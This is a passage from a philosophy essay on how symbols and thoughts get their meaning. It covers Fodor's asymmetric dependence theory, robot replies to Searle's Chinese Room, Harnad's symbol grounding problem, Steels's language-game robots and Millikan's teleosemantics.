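The teacher would have corrected the pupil for calling a cow a horse, and this separates horses from cows. But Fodor objects that the teacher corrects the pupil because the teacher wants HORSE to mean horse, so the theory would explain the content of the pupil's thoughts by the content of the teacher's. His objection works against a teacher who has thoughts, but some corrections don't need one. A pupil who tries to ride a cow will discover the mistake without anyone's help. Dretske's later work similarly tied content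 to functions that a state acquires through learning.

Stampe suggested another way to allow for error, which is to count only what causes a symbol under normal conditions. In normal years a tree adds one ring, so twelve rings mean twelve years, even if a drought once prevented a ring from forming. Similarly, only horses would cause HORSE in good light. Fodor objects that this shows only what HORSE means in good light, and that it could still mean "horse or cow" after dark.

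He also doubts that we can say which conditions are normal without knowing what a thing is for. We know that a thermometer measures air temperature because people make thermometers for that purpose. The width of a coin in someone's pocket varies with both the air temperature and the person's body heat, and there is no reason to call one the thing measured and the other a background condition. In 1984 Fodor thought that mental symbols might get their meaning from natural purposes, which exist without anyone's intending them, but by 1987 he had a theory that did not rely on purposes.

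### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's new idea was that the wrong causes of a symbol depend on the right one. Applied to HORSE, his conditions are these:

1. It is a law that horses cause HORSE tokens.
2. If anything else causes HORSE tokens, it does so only because horses do, and the connection between horses and HORSE doesn't depend on it in return.
3. This dependence holds between the connections as they are now, whichever of them came first.

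If all of these are true, HORSE means horse. The law can have exceptions, unlike a law of physics. In *A Theory of Reference*, one of his Gifford Lectures, Putnam compares it to the kind of law geologists use when they say that, other things being equal, one layer of rock lies below another.

In the example of the 100 tokens, cows on dark nights cause HORSE tokens because they look like horses, and that look causes HORSE tokens. If horses didn't cause HORSE tokens, cows wouldn't either. But if the person carried a torch and stopped mistaking cows for horses, horses would still cause HORSE tokens. So HORSE means horse, and the five tokens caused by cows are mistakes. HORSE would still mean horse even if cows caused 95 of the tokens and horses only 5, and the person would be wrong most of the time. The same reasoning covers the question about jockeys, which makes people think of horses only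 because HORSE is already connected with them.

Cummins objects that the result depends on how we imagine breaking each connection. He uses mice and shrews, but horses and cows illustrate the point equally well. There are three ways to break a connection:

| What changes | Do horses still cause HORSE? | Do cows on dark nights still cause HORSE? |
|---|---|---|
| The look of a horse no longer triggers HORSE | No | No |
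| Horses no longer look like that, perhaps because of a disfiguring disease | No | Yes |
| Cows on dark nights no longer look like that | Yes | No |

To show that cows trigger HORSE only because horses do, Fodor has to imagine that the look of a horse no longer triggers HORSE. To show that horses don't trigger it only because cows do, he has to imagine that cows look different. If we instead imagine that horses look different, cows turn out not to depend on horses to trigger HORSE. Cummins admits that he has no decisive argument against choosing the cases this way, but he thinks a theory that has to choose them so carefully no longer explains why HORSE means horse.

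Fodor answered objections of this kind by arguing that lawful relations between properties are more basic than facts about what would happen to particular things (quoted in Rønning 2008, *Naturalizing Meaning*). On this view, we can know that a law holds without knowing much about what would happen if it didn't. That protects the theory from Cummins's table but makes the theory harder to use, because we were relying on what would happen to find out which connection depended on which.

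Another objection is that the theory is circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why cows should be able to trigger a certain event in the brain only because horses can. The natural answer is that the event means horse and that people mistake cows for horses. But this answer uses the event's meaning to explain the dependence, which was supposed to explain the meaning.

Fodor answers a similar worry with the example of protons, which nobody can see. Tokens of the mental symbol PROTON occur in a physicist's mind only because of instruments, theories and a lot of inference. In a 1987 passage that Cummins quotes, Fodor says that none of this matters as long as protons and PROTON are reliably connected. We can state that the connection exists without mentioning the thoughts that help to maintain it. Cummins compares this to identifying caloric, the fluid that an old theory identified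 with heat, as whatever increases in a pan of water on a lit stove, which picks something out without explaining what it is.

Cummins seems right that Fodor has not explained representation. But the interaction account only has to state the right kind of contact in a way that meets Fodor's 1984 standard, and Fodor's conditions do this if the dependence he describes exists.

A more serious difficulty for the interaction account is that Fodor's conditions might pick out the wrong cause as the meaning of HORSE. Horses cause HORSE tokens only through the senses. Suppose they do so through a single pattern on the retina. If that pattern stopped causing HORSE tokens, horses would stop causing them too. But if horses came to look different, the pattern could still cause HORSE tokens. The horses' ability to cause the tokens therefore depends on the pattern's ability to do so, not the reverse, and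 HORSE would mean the pattern. In a robot with a camera, HORSE would mean a pattern of pixels, so the camera would have given the robot thoughts about its own inputs and none about horses.

Fodor answers that horses cause countless different patterns, and that HORSE doesn't depend on any particular one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this leaves no basic connection. The theory requires the patterns' connection to HORSE to depend on horses' connection to it, but if horses looked and sounded different and so stopped causing HORSE tokens, each of the old patterns could still cause them. Adams and Aizawa (1997), in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*, also reject Fodor's reasons for excluding the patterns. This objection looks harder to answer than the one about circularity, because it threatens the result the theory was meant to deliver.

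Putnam rejects Fodor's theory, although it tries to explain the connection with the world that his own examples made famous. In *A Theory of Reference*, he supposes that people coin the word "superbillionaire" for anyone with at least a hundred billion dollars, and that the half-dozen people who have that much hide the fact and never use the word. They might never cause a token of "superbillionaire", but the word still refers to them. Putnam expects Fodor to reply that the theory doesn't apply to words with definitions. He objects that we would have to interpret a language before we could tell which of its words have definitions, and Fodor wanted a theory that didn't start from interpretation.

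Fodor usually defends his theory by saying that it only states sufficient conditions for meaning, so a critic would have to describe a symbol that meets those conditions but lacks the meaning they give it. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* argues that the theory must also fit actual people's symbols, and that it doesn't, because the laws about those symbols don't depend on one another in the way Fodor describes. If this is correct, the theory might be true of some possible thinkers but not explain how we think about horses.

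### Does contact need a past?

Fodor required the dependence to hold now because historical dependence can give the wrong meaning. When Pavlov trained a dog to salivate at a bell, the bell acquired its effect only because food already made the dog salivate. The bell's effect depended historically on the food's, and not the reverse, but salivating doesn't mean food in the way a thought does. Many children see pictures of horses long before they see a horse, yet HORSE means horse. To explain this, Fodor can say that pictures now cause HORSE tokens only because horses would.

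His laws, such as one about how horses affect HORSE, can therefore hold of a thinker whatever the thinker's history. The robot raised in Beijing and its one-second-old duplicate would respond to everything in the same way, so if the laws hold of the robot, they also hold of the duplicate.

It is less obvious that the laws require actual contact. Suppose the computer in deep space had a camera and would respond to hamburgers if it ever encountered any. It might then satisfy Fodor's conditions without ever having encountered one. This would support the lecturer who asked only that a machine be capable of interacting, and conflict with Putnam's claim that a thinker with no causal contact with trees can't refer to them.

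Cummins describes a case in which the past seems to matter. A girl called Broomhilda belongs to a tribe that needs mice for a potion. Mice are so rare that she has never seen one and wouldn't recognise one, so she learns to catch them by practising on shrews. Cummins thinks that the symbol she acquires means mouse, since the whole purpose of her training is to catch a mouse. Fodor insists that only her present dispositions count, which Cummins finds ad hoc. But Broomhilda's symbol may not get its meaning from her training alone, because she also knows that only mice work in the potion.

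Twin Earth also gave Fodor a reason to consider the past. XYZ has never been near Oscar, but it would cause his WATER tokens if it were. Because he can't tell the liquids apart, any change that stopped one from causing WATER tokens would also stop the other. The two causal links depend on each other equally, so the theory gives no reason to say that WATER means H2O rather than "H2O or XYZ".

In a 1990 version of the theory, Fodor therefore added that the thing meant must actually have caused some tokens of the symbol. H2O has caused some of Oscar's WATER tokens, and XYZ has caused none. The requirement has to apply to each half of the disjunction to exclude "H2O or XYZ" as well, since every sample of H2O is also a sample of H2O or XYZ. This version also counts only rival causes that have actually produced the symbol, so electrodes don't count for people who have never had one in their heads.

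If a symbol needs an actual cause to get its meaning, UNICORN can't get its meaning directly from unicorns, because no unicorn has ever caused a UNICORN token. Fodor would have to treat it as built from simpler symbols, such as those for horses and horns. Requiring an actual cause also doesn't help when two indistinguishable things have both been causes. Jade consists of two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which people once couldn't tell apart, and both caused people's thoughts about jade. In *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), Fodor dropped the requirement, arguing that the laws of nature rule out cases like Twin Earth. He may be right that no other liquid could behave exactly like water, but jade shows that the same problem can arise with real substances, at least for thinkers who lack the chemistry to tell them apart.

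Other philosophers give the past a larger role. Artiga (2012) describes Jesse Prinz's theory, which combines ideas from Fodor and Dretske. For Prinz, a concept must vary with the thing it means, and that thing must also have caused the concept to form. Oscar's concept of water therefore doesn't mean XYZ, because he formed it by encountering H2O.

Robert Rupert's 1999 theory, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, bases meaning on a thinker's whole record of encounters. A symbol for a natural kind, such as an animal or mineral, means the kind that has caused it most efficiently, that is, in the largest share of encounters. Suppose someone has met 100 horses and 200 cows, and 95 of the horses and 5 of the cows caused the symbol HORSE. The rates are 95 per cent for horses and 2.5 per cent for cows, so HORSE means horse. An objection in the encyclopedia is that a child may think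 of pigs whenever someone asks "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" but often fail to recognise a real pig. The question would then cause PIG more efficiently than pigs do, so the theory would imply that PIG means the question.

These theories require different amounts of history. Fodor's 1990 version requires only that hamburgers have caused the symbol at least once. The duplicate's hamburger symbol meets this requirement as soon as the hamburger in front of its cameras causes it. Its symbols for things it hasn't encountered don't. Even the hamburger symbol fails Prinz's requirement, because chance produced it before the duplicate had seen a hamburger.

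## Does putting the program in a robot answer the Chinese Room?

The robot reply to the Chinese Room starts from the fact that most of us know what a hamburger is because we have seen or eaten one, or because somebody described it in terms of things we already knew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, according to this reply, a computer with cameras, microphones, wheels and arms could learn by seeing and doing, as a child does, and so attach meanings to its symbols. Anyone who gives this reply is defending the interaction account, so Searle's charge that the reply gives up Strong AI is not an objection to it. He needs a separate argument that the robot would understand nothing.

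### A man inside the robot

Searle associates the robot reply with Yale. As he reports it, the computer would operate a robot as well as take in and give out symbols. The robot would do something very much like perceiving, walking, hammering nails, eating and drinking. A television camera would let it see, and arms and legs would let it act. Supporters of the reply claimed that this robot, unlike Schank's computer, would have genuine understanding.

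Searle answers by putting the room inside the robot, so that some of the characters the man handles come from the robot's camera and others drive its motors. When the robot faces a hamburger, the camera sends in a string of characters, the man finds the matching rule and copies out another string, and the robot's arm reaches for the hamburger. The man doesn't know that there is a hamburger, a camera or an arm. In a variant that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, the camera's output reaches him as binary digits on a ticker tape in the corner of the room, which only gives him more symbols to look up.

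Searle says that he would be the robot's homunculus, the imagined little man inside the head, but that unlike the traditional homunculus he wouldn't know what was going on. He concludes that he would understand nothing except the rules, and that the robot would have no intentional states, since it would be "simply moving about as a result of its electrical wiring and its program".

### Does the robot fail to understand, or only the man?

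It is hard to deny that the man understands nothing, but it is less clear why the robot would understand nothing either. The man's lack of understanding refutes the interaction account only if he is the one who has the right kind of contact with the world.

Searle could insist that the man is in contact with the hamburger too, because light from it causes the marks he reads. This would refute only a version of the interaction account on which any causal chain from hamburgers to symbols is enough. A defender can exclude the man, whose eyes detect only paper, by requiring that the system's own sensors detect the hamburger and that the system can act on what they detect.

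The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts what the robot and the man might say. Asked in Chinese what it sees, the robot might answer "My old friend Shakey". If we phoned the man and asked him the same question in English, he might complain about the same four walls. And if the robot smashed much of Tokyo while the man went on following his rules, he wouldn't be guilty of anything. So the man's ignorance can't settle whether the robot understands Chinese, though none of this proves that it does.

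The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden made a related point in 1988. In her view, people see bean sprouts and understand English, and their brains make this possible but don't do the seeing or understanding themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she calls it a category mistake to treat the brain as having intelligence, when it is only the causal basis of intelligence. The man in the robot does the job of its brain, so if Boden is right, we should no more expect to find understanding inside the robot's head than inside a person's.

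Dennett had said something similar in his own commentary on Searle, that he understands English but his brain doesn't. In an exchange in The New York Review of Books, he quotes Searle's retort that this is as implausible as saying that he digests pizza but his stomach doesn't. The retort has some force, because we do say that both people and stomachs digest food. But Searle has to show that the whole can never understand unless the part that follows the rules does, and an example in which a person and a part of the person do the same thing doesn't show that.

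Searle makes another argument, about the robot itself, in his answer to the combination reply. Supporters of that reply imagine a robot that behaves just like a person and has a computer in its skull simulating every synapse of a human brain. Searle agrees that we would find it irresistible to credit this robot with a mind if we knew nothing more about it. But if we learned that a man inside was matching meaningless symbols by rule, he thinks we would regard the robot as "an ingenious mechanical dummy". He argues that we had attributed a mind to the robot to explain its behaviour, and we would no longer need that explanation.

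A similar argument would deprive animals of minds. If neuroscientists could explain a dog's every movement by the firing of its neurons, they wouldn't need to mention its desires, but the dog would still have them. Searle thinks dogs have minds because we can't otherwise make sense of their behaviour and because their bodies are made of the same sort of stuff as ours. Complete neuroscience would remove the first reason and leave only the second. His verdict on the robot therefore seems to depend on what the robot is made of, and very little on the man inside it. Someone who doesn't already share Searle's view of the brain's causal powers can accept everything in the thought experiment and still think that the robot understands.

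### Is a man the wrong kind of link?

In *Searle on what only brains can do* (1980), a commentary on Searle's paper, Fodor conceded that the program is not enough, but objected that a man in the robot's head provides the wrong kind of causal connection to the world. He admitted that nobody knew which connections were the right ones.

Fodor changed his position in a 1991 piece, *Yin and Yang in the Chinese Room*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he now held that something runs a program only if each symbol directly causes its effect. A stored symbol in a computer acts directly on the circuits, but a symbol in the room has an effect only because a man reads it, consults a rule and decides to obey. On this view, Searle in the room is not running the program, so his ignorance of Chinese is not evidence about whether something that did run it would understand the language.

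This goes much further than the 1980 commentary. If the man isn't running C, the premise "I could run C without coming to understand Chinese" is unsupported, and the original argument against Strong AI fails without any need for a robot. Searle called this "perhaps the most desperate" criticism he had received. He complained that Fodor claimed, without argument, that the man fails to carry out the steps of the program precisely because he sets out to do so.

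Searle seems right that the definition is strange. During the Second World War, Turing wrote instructions in English for human "computers", workers who didn't need to know what their calculations were for. We would naturally say they were running his programs.

A story in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also makes it doubtful that a man in the causal chain prevents understanding. A disease destroys one of Otto's neurons, and surgeons replace it with an artificial one that Searle, in his room, unknowingly controls by radio. When the neighbouring neurons fire, a light comes on in the room. Searle follows his program and works some switches, and the artificial neuron releases the chemicals the old one would have released. Apart from the delay, Otto behaves as he always did, and it is hard to believe that he stops understanding language because one step in his brain now goes through a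 man. But the story is awkward for both Searle and Fodor, because Otto's understanding would depend partly on a man who has no idea what Otto is talking about. As the disease spreads, Searle controls more and more neurons, and he would have to say at what point Otto stops understanding.

Fodor didn't need to exclude the man. On his later theory of meaning, it doesn't matter what lies between a symbol and the thing it means, as long as the two are reliably connected. A man who follows his rules without mistakes could be part of a reliable connection between hamburgers and the robot's symbol for them. The symbol could then mean hamburger for the robot, even though it means nothing to the man. This seems a better answer to Searle than either of Fodor's own, because it doesn't change Searle's story.

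### What the program has to do

The robot reply connects the symbols with things such as hamburgers, but by itself it leaves open what is supposed to do the understanding. In a 1986 paper, *What's really going on in Searle's "Chinese room"*, Georges Rey combined it with the systems reply by attributing understanding to the whole robot, including its sensors and limbs.

In 2002 he added an account of what the program would have to be like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he accused Searle of treating functionalism as if it were behaviourism, which looks only at what goes into a system and what comes out. A functionalist also cares about how the system gets from one to the other. Rey's own theory doesn't attribute thought to everything that passes the Turing test. Nor does it say that people understand a language by consulting something like a conversation manual, which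 is roughly what Searle's rule book resembles. He describes a "modest mind", a system that can do the following:

- perceive its surroundings
- draw deductive and inductive inferences
- make decisions on the basis of its goals and its representations of how the world is
- process natural language by translating it into and out of its own internal representations

These abilities have to work together. Suppose someone tells a robot with a modest mind, in Chinese, that the snack bar has run out of hamburgers. The robot translates the sentence into the same kind of internal representation that it forms when it looks at an empty counter. It can then infer that going to the snack bar won't get it a hamburger, and go somewhere else. If there are hamburgers after all, its representation is false. Rey thinks that to explain what such a robot does, we would have to attribute the same beliefs and goals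 to it as to an ordinary Chinese speaker.

Searle's man could still carry out this program by hand, and the robot's inferences would be more squiggles to him, so Rey's list doesn't stop Searle from retelling his story. But it does answer his charge that the robot is a dummy. The rules explain why the man copied out one string and not another, but they are much less helpful in explaining why the robot walked past the snack bar, or in predicting that it would also have done so if it had read the news on a sign. To explain or predict that behavior, we need to know what the robot wants and believes.

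Boden also argues that a program isn't pure syntax, because running it makes a machine do things. These "procedural consequences", she writes, give a program a "toehold in semantics". An instruction to compare two strings has a meaning for the machine in the limited sense that it makes the machine compare them. This doesn't yet make the program's symbols stand for objects. Searle grants that programs have a causal power of this kind, but says it is only the power to produce the next stage of the program. He has a point about an isolated computer, since comparing strings has nothing to do with hamburgers. In a robot, though, some instructions make an arm reach for a hamburger, and Boden thinks a robot could in this way have the causal powers it needs to refer to hamburgers.

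### Harnad's symbol grounding problem

In 1990, Harnad took the Chinese Room as the starting point for a more general problem, which he called the symbol grounding problem. He asked how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them when it can connect them only with other meaningless symbols. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese would face this problem. Every definition would lead to more characters, never to the things they stand for.

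His proposed solution begins with the senses. Taddeo and Floridi, in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005), divide it into three stages:

1. Iconisation: the system forms an internal analogue copy of the pattern that an object produces on its sensors.
2. Discrimination: it compares these copies, judges how alike they are, and picks out the features that stay the same across objects of one kind.
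3. Identification: it gives a single name to everything that has those features.

A robot that has seen many horses from different angles could find what the views have in common and connect the symbol "horse" with it. If it had done the same for stripes, it could learn what a zebra is from the words "striped horse", without having seen one. Harnad proposed using neural networks, which learn to sort inputs into classes, to find the sensory patterns, and a symbol system to combine the names. He thought both were needed because a symbol system alone has no connection with the things its symbols stand for, and neural networks, in his view, couldn't combine symbols systematically.

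The same idea leads Harnad to a different answer to Searle's story about the robot. He accepts the original Chinese Room argument, and in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2* (2001) he explains why he thinks it works. Normally we can't check whether something else has a mind, because we can't become that thing. But if understanding Chinese were just being in a certain computational state, anyone could get into that state by running the program and then see whether they understood. Harnad calls this "Searle's Periscope".

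The periscope works only if the system does nothing except compute. Harnad distinguishes the typed Turing test, T2, which a pen pal could pass, from T3, which also tests everything people can do with their senses and limbs. To pass T3, a machine has to detect light and move objects, and following rules about symbols can't replace these physical processes. In Searle's robot, the camera has already done the sensing by the time the characters reach the man. He can take over the computing but not the sensing, so he is never the whole system, and his failure to understand doesn't show that the system doesn't understand.

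The man could memorise the robot's rules, as in Searle's answer to the systems reply, but he can't memorise its camera. If he used his own eyes and hands instead, he would see hamburgers whenever the relevant characters came up. Crane expects that a man who had memorised the rules and then lived among Chinese speakers would soon work out what the symbols meant. Searle's remaining option is to suppose that surgeons implant the camera in the man's head, where it sends him strings of digits. Nothing in the system would then lie outside him, but he still wouldn't be doing what the camera does. The dispute about the memorised rules would also return, because something false of the man could be true of a system inside him.

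Harnad's argument protects the robot from Searle's refutation, but it gives us little reason to think that the robot understands. An ordinary computer can run a neural network, so the man could do that part by hand too. The machinery would only have to turn light into digits and digits into movement, and it would be surprising if this simple step produced understanding by itself. Putnam's examples suggest a better reason to think the camera matters. Even if it does something trivial to the light, it connects the robot's symbols with hamburgers rather than with something else.

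Harnad thinks Searle showed that cognition can't be computation alone, but went too far in directing research towards the brain, because a machine that both computes and senses might also have a mind. He adds that such a machine wouldn't rescue the theory that the mind is only a program. His view fits the interaction account well, apart from his doubts about whether the machine would feel anything.

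### A ban on built-in meanings

If engineers told a robot which camera patterns go with which words, its symbols would get their meaning from the engineers. Taddeo and Floridi therefore propose a test, the zero semantical commitment condition, that any solution to the grounding problem must pass. The robot must not start with any meanings installed, and nobody may supply them later. It may have sensors, motors, algorithms and other abilities, as long as none of these contain meanings.

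In "Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem" (2005), Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi reviewed eight proposals for how a machine's symbols could get their meaning, and concluded that all of them failed, including Harnad's. Their example is an imaginary robot called PERC, which is supposed to form the category "quadruped animal" from camera images. If PERC's neural network learns from examples that people have chosen and corrected, the category comes from those people. If the network looks for patterns without supervision, it still needs built-in biases about which features to look for, and someone has to check that the patterns make sense. In both cases, they argue, PERC has had help from someone who already knows what a quadruped is.

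Taddeo and Floridi's objection to supervised learning is reasonable, at least if the question is where meaning first comes from. The idea that every built-in bias is a hidden meaning is harder to accept. Human babies also start with biases about what to notice, and if those counted against them, our own words would fail the test. Vincent Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, argues that nothing can satisfy the condition, including Taddeo and Floridi's own later solution. A more useful test would forbid only borrowed meanings, which a robot's symbols have because someone else's thoughts already have them.

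### Robots that made up their own words

The artificial intelligence researcher Luc Steels tried to build robots that had meanings of their own. In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?* (2008), he argues that the meanings in earlier robots came from people. Shakey, a robot of the early 1970s, could obey an instruction to go into the next room and approach the big pyramid in the corner. It found the pyramid, worked out a plan and carried it out. But its designers had decided what would count as big and as a pyramid, and had programmed the connections between the words and the world. Later robots learned such connections from examples, but people still chose the examples and supplied the words.

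His own experiments used machines that acted without human help once an experiment had begun. The early ones were cameras that could turn and tilt. Later he used Sony's dog-like AIBO robots and its humanoid QRIO robots, which were 60 centimetres tall and had cameras, microphones and touch sensors. The robots played what Steels called language games, which are routine exchanges between two robots with a shared goal. One of these was a guessing game about colours:

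1. Two robots walk up to a table with colour samples on it, and one of them becomes the speaker at random.
2. The speaker chooses a sample and finds a colour category that fits it but none of the others.
3. It says its word for that category.
4. The hearer recalls the category it connects with the word, looks for a sample that fits, and points to it.
5. The game succeeds if this is the sample the speaker chose.

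The robots needed new categories when their existing ones couldn't distinguish the chosen sample from the others. If a red, an orange and a blue sample are on the table and the speaker has chosen the blue one, it needs only a rough division between blue and everything else. If it has chosen the orange one, it needs a category that excludes red, and it has to create one if it has none.

*Language Games for Autonomous Robots* (Steels, 2001) describes robots that settle on words through repeated games. Each robot keeps scores for the links between its words and its categories, and adjusts them according to whether a game succeeds or fails. Words that help the robots find the right sample become established, so a group can arrive at a shared vocabulary that nobody designed. In 2008 Steels declared the grounding problem solved because his robots had bodies, made their own distinctions, agreed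 on their own words and got better at the game.

Taddeo and Floridi published their review before this announcement, but we can apply their condition to it. The robots do better than PERC in one respect, because no person has to check their categories. They lose games when a category doesn't help them find the right sample. But Steels gave them the script of the game, the ability to attend to the same objects and the means of forming colour categories. Taddeo and Floridi would probably count some of this as built-in meaning, since they object even to the biases of an unsupervised network. If the condition forbids only borrowed meanings, the robots' colour words come much closer to meeting it, because the categories they stand for aren't copies of ours.

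It is less clear how far this success extends beyond colours. In *Language and the game of life*, a commentary on a simulated version of the game, Harnad objected that colours are not typical of categories in general and that language is more than naming. He thinks language evolved because it let people learn new categories by instruction, as with the striped horse, instead of by trial and error. Steels's robots used words to show each other which sample they had chosen. By 2012 Steels was more cautious, writing in the abstract of a talk, *Tackling the symbol grounding problem*, that some aspects of the problem were solved and others were not.

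Even a complete success wouldn't have persuaded Searle, because the man in his Chinese Room could have sat inside one of the robots and adjusted its scores without knowing that they had anything to do with colours. Steels recognises that if intentionality depends on biochemistry, as Searle believes, we can't learn anything about it from experiments with robots. But the experiments matter to someone who accepts the interaction account, because they let us describe a kind of contact with the world without using words like "meaning" or "understanding".

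Another doubt is that the robots' goals came from their designer. Steels says that a feature of the world is meaningful to someone if it matters to them, as the colour of a mushroom matters to a person who could be poisoned. Orange mattered to his robots only because he had given them a game in which it did. Later work has looked for goals that belong more to the machine itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2016 paper by Tom Ziemke, who argues that a robot with layers of bodily regulation, somewhat like those that keep an animal alive, might have a basis for emotion and meaning. It also cites Mark Seligman, who argued in 2019 only that language-processing systems grounded in perception have the potential for intentionality. A robot that had to keep its own battery charged would need to tell a socket from a wall even if no one had taught it a game. But its designers would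 still have given it the tendency to recharge, whereas animals got their tendency to eat from natural selection.

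## Why would a mind also need the right history?

Nobody designed the heart, yet it has a function. It is for pumping blood, and a diseased heart that can no longer pump is still for pumping blood. Defenders of the history account think that some states inside us have functions of this kind, and that this explains how a thought can be about something and still be false. Their reasoning is roughly this:

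1. A state represents something only if it could misrepresent it.
2. It could misrepresent it only if there is something the state is supposed to indicate.
3. What causes the state now, or would cause it, does not settle what it is supposed to indicate.
4. Only its history can settle that.
5. So a state represents something only if it has the right history.

The disjunction problem supports the third claim, because we can't tell which HORSE tokens are mistakes from a list of their causes. Counting only the normal causes doesn't help if "normal" means frequent. *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, a set of lecture notes, gives the example of a red face, which could be a sign of sunburn, exertion, overheating or embarrassment. Fodor's theory of asymmetric dependence conflicts with the third claim, so problems with that theory support the history account. The fourth claim is at least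 as open to dispute, since someone could say that a state is supposed to indicate whatever it would now be useful for the animal to know about, regardless of the past.

### Functions with a past

The American philosopher Ruth Garrett Millikan set out the best-known historical account of functions in her 1984 book, *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*. Roughly, a thing has F as a "proper function" if earlier things of its kind did F and this helps explain why it exists now. Our ancestors' hearts pumped blood and also made a thumping noise. Only the pumping helped those ancestors survive and pass on the genes for hearts, so pumping is a proper function of the heart and the noise is a side effect.

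*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) argues that theories of function that leave out history go wrong about things that can't do what they are for. A defective can opener may not open a can, and a mating display may fail to attract a mate. Millikan contrasts her account with Robert Cummins's, on which a part's function is what it contributes to the working of a larger system. Clouds contribute rain to the water cycle, so making rain could be their function in Cummins's sense, but clouds have no purpose. A thing can also have a function that it rarely performs. Most sperm never reach an egg, but sperm exist today because a few did.

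A critic could reply that a diseased heart is for pumping because most hearts pump now. But the critic must also explain what makes the diseased organ a heart. If it can't pump and has an abnormal shape, the best explanation is that it descends from other hearts, which is a fact about its history.

Several philosophers objected that William Harvey discovered the heart's function without knowing about natural selection. Millikan answers that she isn't describing what people have in mind when they say "function". She compares her definition to the chemist's definition of water as H2O, which was true of water before anyone had heard of hydrogen. Her view also implies that if an exact copy of you formed by chance, its heart would have no function, and she defends this odd consequence with the same comparison.

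The definition also has to cover new things, such as the concept of a hamburger, which played no part in our ancestors' survival. Millikan therefore allows a new thing to get a function from the mechanism that produced it. When a chameleon sits on an unfamiliar surface, its skin may form a pattern that no chameleon has had before. The pattern still has the function of hiding the chameleon, because the mechanism that produced it has the function of matching the skin to the surface. Similarly, a new concept could get a function from the brain mechanisms that form concepts.

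### Who uses the signal?

Hearts have functions without being about anything, so a theory of meaning needs more than functions. Millikan also looks at how a signal is used. An animal, or part of one, produces the signal, and something else, which she calls the consumer, responds to it. The signal represents whatever has to be true for the consumer's response to do its job in the normal way.

In *Teleosemantics*, the philosopher David Papineau illustrates this with the vervet monkeys of Kenya, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. The leopard call makes them run into the trees, the eagle call makes them look up, and the snake call makes them look down. Running into a tree is a good way to survive a leopard, so the leopard call means that a leopard is near, even if a nervous monkey sometimes gives it when there isn't one.

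The consumer's needs can differ from what the signal responds to. Certain bacteria contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, that pull them away from surface water, where the oxygen is poisonous to them. The magnets respond only to magnetism, but *Ruth Millikan's Biosemantics* (2007), a blog post, quotes a passage in which Millikan says the bacterium needs only a pull towards oxygen-free water. On her view, the pull represents the direction of oxygen-free water. If a misplaced bar magnet draws the bacterium up into the oxygen and kills it, the pull has misrepresented that direction.

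Critics complained that this would give bacteria minds. Millikan answers that human beliefs have several features that bacteria's simple signals lack. Someone who accepts the history account can add that a bacterium doesn't run the right program, so the account doesn't imply that it has a mind.

### The frog and the fly

The frog is the standard test case for these theories. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues described cells in the frog's retina that respond to small dark objects moving across its view. The frog snaps at such objects, which are usually flies. It will also snap at a lead pellet tossed past it, and it will starve among dead flies because they don't move.

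Philosophers have proposed at least three contents for the signal that makes the frog snap. They differ about when the signal is true:

| What passes the frog | "Fly" | "Food" | "Small dark moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fly | True | True | True |
| Edible beetle | False | True | True |
| Poisonous fly | True | False | True |
| Lead pellet | False | False | True |

Fodor objected that natural selection can't determine whether a frog represents flies or small dark moving things. Where the frog's ancestors lived, nearly all the small dark moving things were flies, which were food. A frog built to catch flies and a frog built to catch small dark moving things would have eaten the same meals and left the same number of offspring. If so, history can't settle what the frog represents any better than present causes can. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* calls this the indeterminacy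 problem, which a theory has if it supports several contents where science and common sense would support only one.

One reply uses a distinction that the philosopher Elliott Sober drew in 1984 with a child's toy. The toy is a tube containing balls of several sizes and a series of sieves that let only the smallest balls fall to the bottom. The smallest balls all happen to be green. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small, because their size explains why they fell through and their colour doesn't. Similarly, frogs that caught small dark things did better because those things were nourishing. It mattered that the things were flies only because flies are nourishing. This favours "food" as the description of what the frog represents.

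Millikan's theory gives much the same answer for a different reason. The frog's stomach is one of the signal's consumers, and it can do its job only if it receives food. She adds that an almost identical image on a male hoverfly's retina represents a passing female, because the male's response can succeed only if a female is there. The two animals' eyes and images could be nearly the same, so any difference in content has to come from how the animals use the image.

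The philosopher Karen Neander defended the view that the frog's signal means "small dark moving thing". She argued that a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet is seeing as well as any frog can, and that physiologists explain how frogs catch prey by saying which visible features their brains detect. The usual objection is that the signal could then never be false. Neander replied that it would be false if a damaged frog produced it in response to a large, slow snail.

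Paul Pietroski's 1992 story of the kimus also counts against letting the consumer alone determine what a state represents. A mutation gives one of these imaginary animals a mechanism that responds to red. Its descendants enjoy the sight of red, so every dawn they climb a hill towards the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from snorfs, predators that hunt in the valley at that hour, and so the mechanism spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state that sends a kimu uphill seems to mean that there are no snorfs that way. But this could all happen without any kimu ever seeing a snorf, and it is much more natural to say that the state represents red.

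The two sides may be describing different states. The signal from the frog's eye could mean that something small and dark is moving, while a later state that controls swallowing could mean that there is food. Dennett takes the more radical view that when two interpretations of an evolved signal both have good support, there is no further fact about which is correct.

Even without this dispute, the past fits too many descriptions. Every fly that a frog's ancestors ate was eaten before 2100, so their record fits both "catch flies" and "catch flies until 2100 and pebbles after that". Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, takes up a puzzle of this kind and proposes that a mechanism's function depends on what explains its ancestors' success, not on every description that fits their behaviour. The part about pebbles played no role in any frog's survival.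 This solution works well against invented alternatives, but not against "small dark moving thing", since detecting such things helps explain how the frog's ancestors ate.

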